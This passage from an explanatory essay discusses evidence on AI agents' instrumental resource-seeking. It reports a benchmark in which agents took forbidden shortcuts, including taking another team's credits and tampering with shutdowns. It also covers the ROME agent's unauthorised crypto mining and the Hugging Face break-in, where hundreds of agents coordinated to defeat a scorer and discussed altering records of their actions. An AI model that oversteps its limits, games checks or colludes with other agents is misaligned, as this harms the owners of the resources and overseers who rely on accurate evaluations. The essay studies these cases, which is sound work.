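The two versions with a permitted shortcut give the most direct evidence on whether the behaviour was chosen or trained. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. A model that took shortcuts out of habit, or that was acting out a story about a scheming machine, would have been less likely to stop when the shortcut became useless. The comparison is therefore evidence that agents choose means for their usefulness. It provides little evidence about how dangerous they are,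 because using a permitted shortcut breaks no rule.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the count from 4 to 37, as the rule about marginal utility would predict. The shortcut could add very little while the official route was open, because the agents completed almost 99 per cent of the jobs, but it could make the difference between success and failure once that route was blocked. Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect.

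Even with the route blocked, the agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. An agent that saw the shortcut and cared only about finishing the job would have taken it every time. Some agents may have missed it, but others recognised the rule and followed it. In one run of the credits job, GPT-5.5 found that it was 500 credits short, reported this and left the job unfinished. In the same situation, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

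GLM-5.1 took exactly the 500 credits it was short. Covering a shortfall is a fixed target, like making a million paperclips, so taking more would not have helped. The benchmark can therefore show that an agent will take resources it needs for a job, but not whether it would keep taking them if its goal always had a use for more.

The models also differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs and account for 57 of the 86 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it in 168 runs each. This is compatible with Omohundro's view, since he expected the drives only where nobody had counteracted them, and training a model to follow rules is a way of counteracting them. The results suggest that counteracting them can work, at least on short jobs like these.

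The number of cases also varied by job. Moving credits, overriding the maintenance block and interfering with one of the scheduled shutdowns account for 73 cases. The other four jobs, including the one about AI chips, account for the remaining 13 cases, in 960 runs. So the agents took another team's credits much more often than they used another account's computing allowance. The reason isn't clear, because the jobs differ in many ways besides the resource at stake.

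Three AI models then reviewed the records of all 86 cases, with further AI-assisted checks. The review supported counting 83 as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 78 of these, the agent connected the shortcut to its task in its own text, and in 74 it had tried the official route first, which is consistent with an agent looking for another means after its first one fails. The other three of the 86 cases were probably errors in the automatic scoring, and in two of them the agent had refused to tamper with the shutdown.

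Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed the jobs to resemble ordinary work because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test or thinks it is playing a part. They found 11 runs in which an agent clearly wrote that it might be in a test, and the agent took the shortcut in only one of them. A model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models attempted three of the jobs with the official route blocked, and they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report problems instead of breaking rules, a statement of the specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report being stuck, which counted as completing the job. With the reporting option, 14 runs ended in such a report. The reminder works like the short texts that strongly changed Qwen3's behaviour in the steerability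 experiment. The reporting option works more like the town's offer of better pay to the chess robot, since it makes the permitted choice worth more to the agent.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The most widely reported case of an AI gathering resources outside such a test involves ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-backed team was training to carry out long tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

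Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital money. The team reported that the agent had diverted chips from training to mining, which raised the team's costs, and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

The story reached the news in March 2026. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to the convergent instrumental goals that safety researchers had warned about. An online post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, went further, claiming the agent had concluded that money would help it complete its task.

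*Let It Flow* doesn't support that claim, as several commenters on the post pointed out. The team wrote that the prompts had not asked for mining and the tasks did not require it, and called the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The paper's account quotes none of the agent's reasoning, gives no purpose for the money, and doesn't report that the agent received or spent any. Mining would be an instrumental goal only if the agent had some use for the proceeds, as the chess robot has for money that buys lessons.

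Showing that training rewarded the mining is just as hard. Automatic tests checked whether the agent had completed its training tasks, and mining would not have helped it pass them. The agent may have discovered mining by chance in a training process that didn't penalise it.

ROME may not have done the mining. The team said the incident happened during reinforcement learning, but described it in a section about preparing training data. Models stronger than ROME produced many of the example runs in that data, and one commenter suspected that one of those models did the mining.

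Another commenter relayed a statement, attributed to Alibaba, that a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If so, the mining was a misguided attempt at the assigned task, not an attempt to make money. However, the statement also says the incident was confined to an isolated environment, which conflicts with the team's own report of unauthorised outside connections. The statement may concern a different incident, and the only source for it is a single relayed post.

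Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the team had tightened its restrictions and changed its training process, and that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions. The team's logs are fairly good evidence that an agent misused computing power, but without the agent's reasoning, they can't show that it did so as a means to another goal.

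### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had much better access to the agents' reasoning in this case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a member of Redwood Research's staff. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including what they wrote to themselves as they worked.

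The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks them to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an unsolvable task by accident. Similarly, in the benchmark, blocking the official route did more than anything else to make agents take the shortcut.

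Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR later found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to get past this check.

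This is resource-seeking of the chosen kind, since the agents pursued something only because they thought it would help them pass. Along the way, they also acquired resources in the ordinary sense. They used a rented computing environment that belonged to another company's customer, and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. METR described the rented environment as part of the infrastructure for the cheating projects. But the agents did not attack Hugging Face to stockpile computing power or money.

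The agents most wanted information, which isn't one of Omohundro's four basic resources. It was valuable to them because it could change what they decided to submit, which is the reason given by Good's theorem. Once an agent had learned how to satisfy the scorer, it would have had no further use for facts about the scorer.

The agents were in a similar position to Bostrom's AI with its million paperclips. Each agent's goal was only to pass one test, and they had what that seemed to require. But they doubted it would count, so hundreds of them kept working for days. Bostrom had used a thought experiment to argue that a modest goal need not lead to modest behaviour. Something like it happened here, although the agents were uncertain about the rules rather than their own memories.

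However, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. They were therefore not simply maximising their own scores. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. This inclination to help is not an instrumental goal, and it may account for much of the attack's size.

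Training may also explain some of this behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If agents had earned rewards during training by fooling scorers, their interest in this scorer could have been partly habit. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, so its report can't show whether the agents acted from habit or choice.

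The investigation had other limits. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though it said these agents were often unreliable. It could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR said it had noted any redaction important to its conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases and investigate the most serious, to learn what motives led to the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Researchers would need the same information to tell whether the resource-seeking in each incident was trained or chosen.

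*Institutional AI* (2026) cites an earlier systematic review that found no clear example of an AI system fully and intentionally seeking power. It attributes this to systems probably not yet being sophisticated enough, rather than to a fault in the theory. The lack of examples alone can't support that explanation, because the review would also have found none if AI systems had no tendency to seek power. The Hugging Face agents came later, and they planned and worked together to get access that nobody had given them, though they wanted it to pass a test. When they discussed tampering with the records of their actions, METR found that their stated aim was always to deceive the automatic scorer, never people.

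### Do models waste computation?

There is less evidence about the efficiency drive, and much of it comes from tasks that people assigned, such as the processor that a startup's AI agents designed. An agent with an efficiency drive would save resources even when nobody had told it to.

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They seem an obvious place to look for either drive because every step uses computation. Some clearly use more than they need, such as the models in SimulCost that kept running physics simulations after they had a good enough result.

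The ROME team found that a model can learn such wasteful habits from its training examples. Training on "overthinking" samples, in which the reasoning was wordy, repetitive or self-contradictory, made the model less efficient at its tasks and worse at using tools. Training on reasoning without tool use tended to make it call tools repeatedly for no benefit.

A long answer isn't always a sign of waste, though. In the simplified formula that Alparslan and colleagues give for training with checkable rewards, the reward depends only on whether the answer passes the check, so length isn't penalized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more reasoning raises a model's chance of a correct answer as follows, and that a designer could subtract one point for every 1,000 words.

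| Words of reasoning | Chance of a correct answer | Score after the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 89 |
| 2,000 | 94% | 92 |
| 4,000 | 95% | 91 |
| 8,000 | 95% | 87 |

Without the penalty, the model scores best with 4,000 or more words of reasoning. Going from 2,000 words to 4,000 gains it one percentage point, with no deduction for the extra words. It scores the same with 8,000 words as with 4,000, so training doesn't push it to cut the extra 4,000. With the penalty, it scores best with 2,000 words.

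If a real model shortened its reasoning under such a penalty, that would be a trained behaviour, like collecting keys. Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that could use the saved resource for another goal. A model that answers one question at a time can't carry over the computation it saves, so even a perfectly rational one would have no reason to save any. A better test would give an agent a fixed amount of computation for several tasks, without advice on how to divide it, and check whether the agent shifted computation to where extra computation would help most.

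The Hugging Face agents were in a situation close to this test. Each had a limited budget for its task, and nobody had asked them to pool their efforts. One agent that had become a leading coordinator noted that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and assigned different lines of work to different agents. Others recruited agents for experiments that were likely to ruin the run of any agent that tried them. They looked for agents with little budget left, and one told a recruit that the recruit's run had no scoring value left to lose, while the experiment could save hundreds of others.

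This is the reasoning behind the resource balance principle. A run that can no longer succeed has almost no marginal utility in its original task, so the group loses very little by using it for something else. The agents may have worked this out from their situation or may have been following advice on delegation and teamwork that is common in human writing, and METR's records aren't enough to tell which.

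The agents were also very inefficient in some ways. They sometimes came into conflict over shared work, and METR found it hard to tell how much their coordination had helped or distracted them. The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on, and the answers they had found in the first few hours would have passed.
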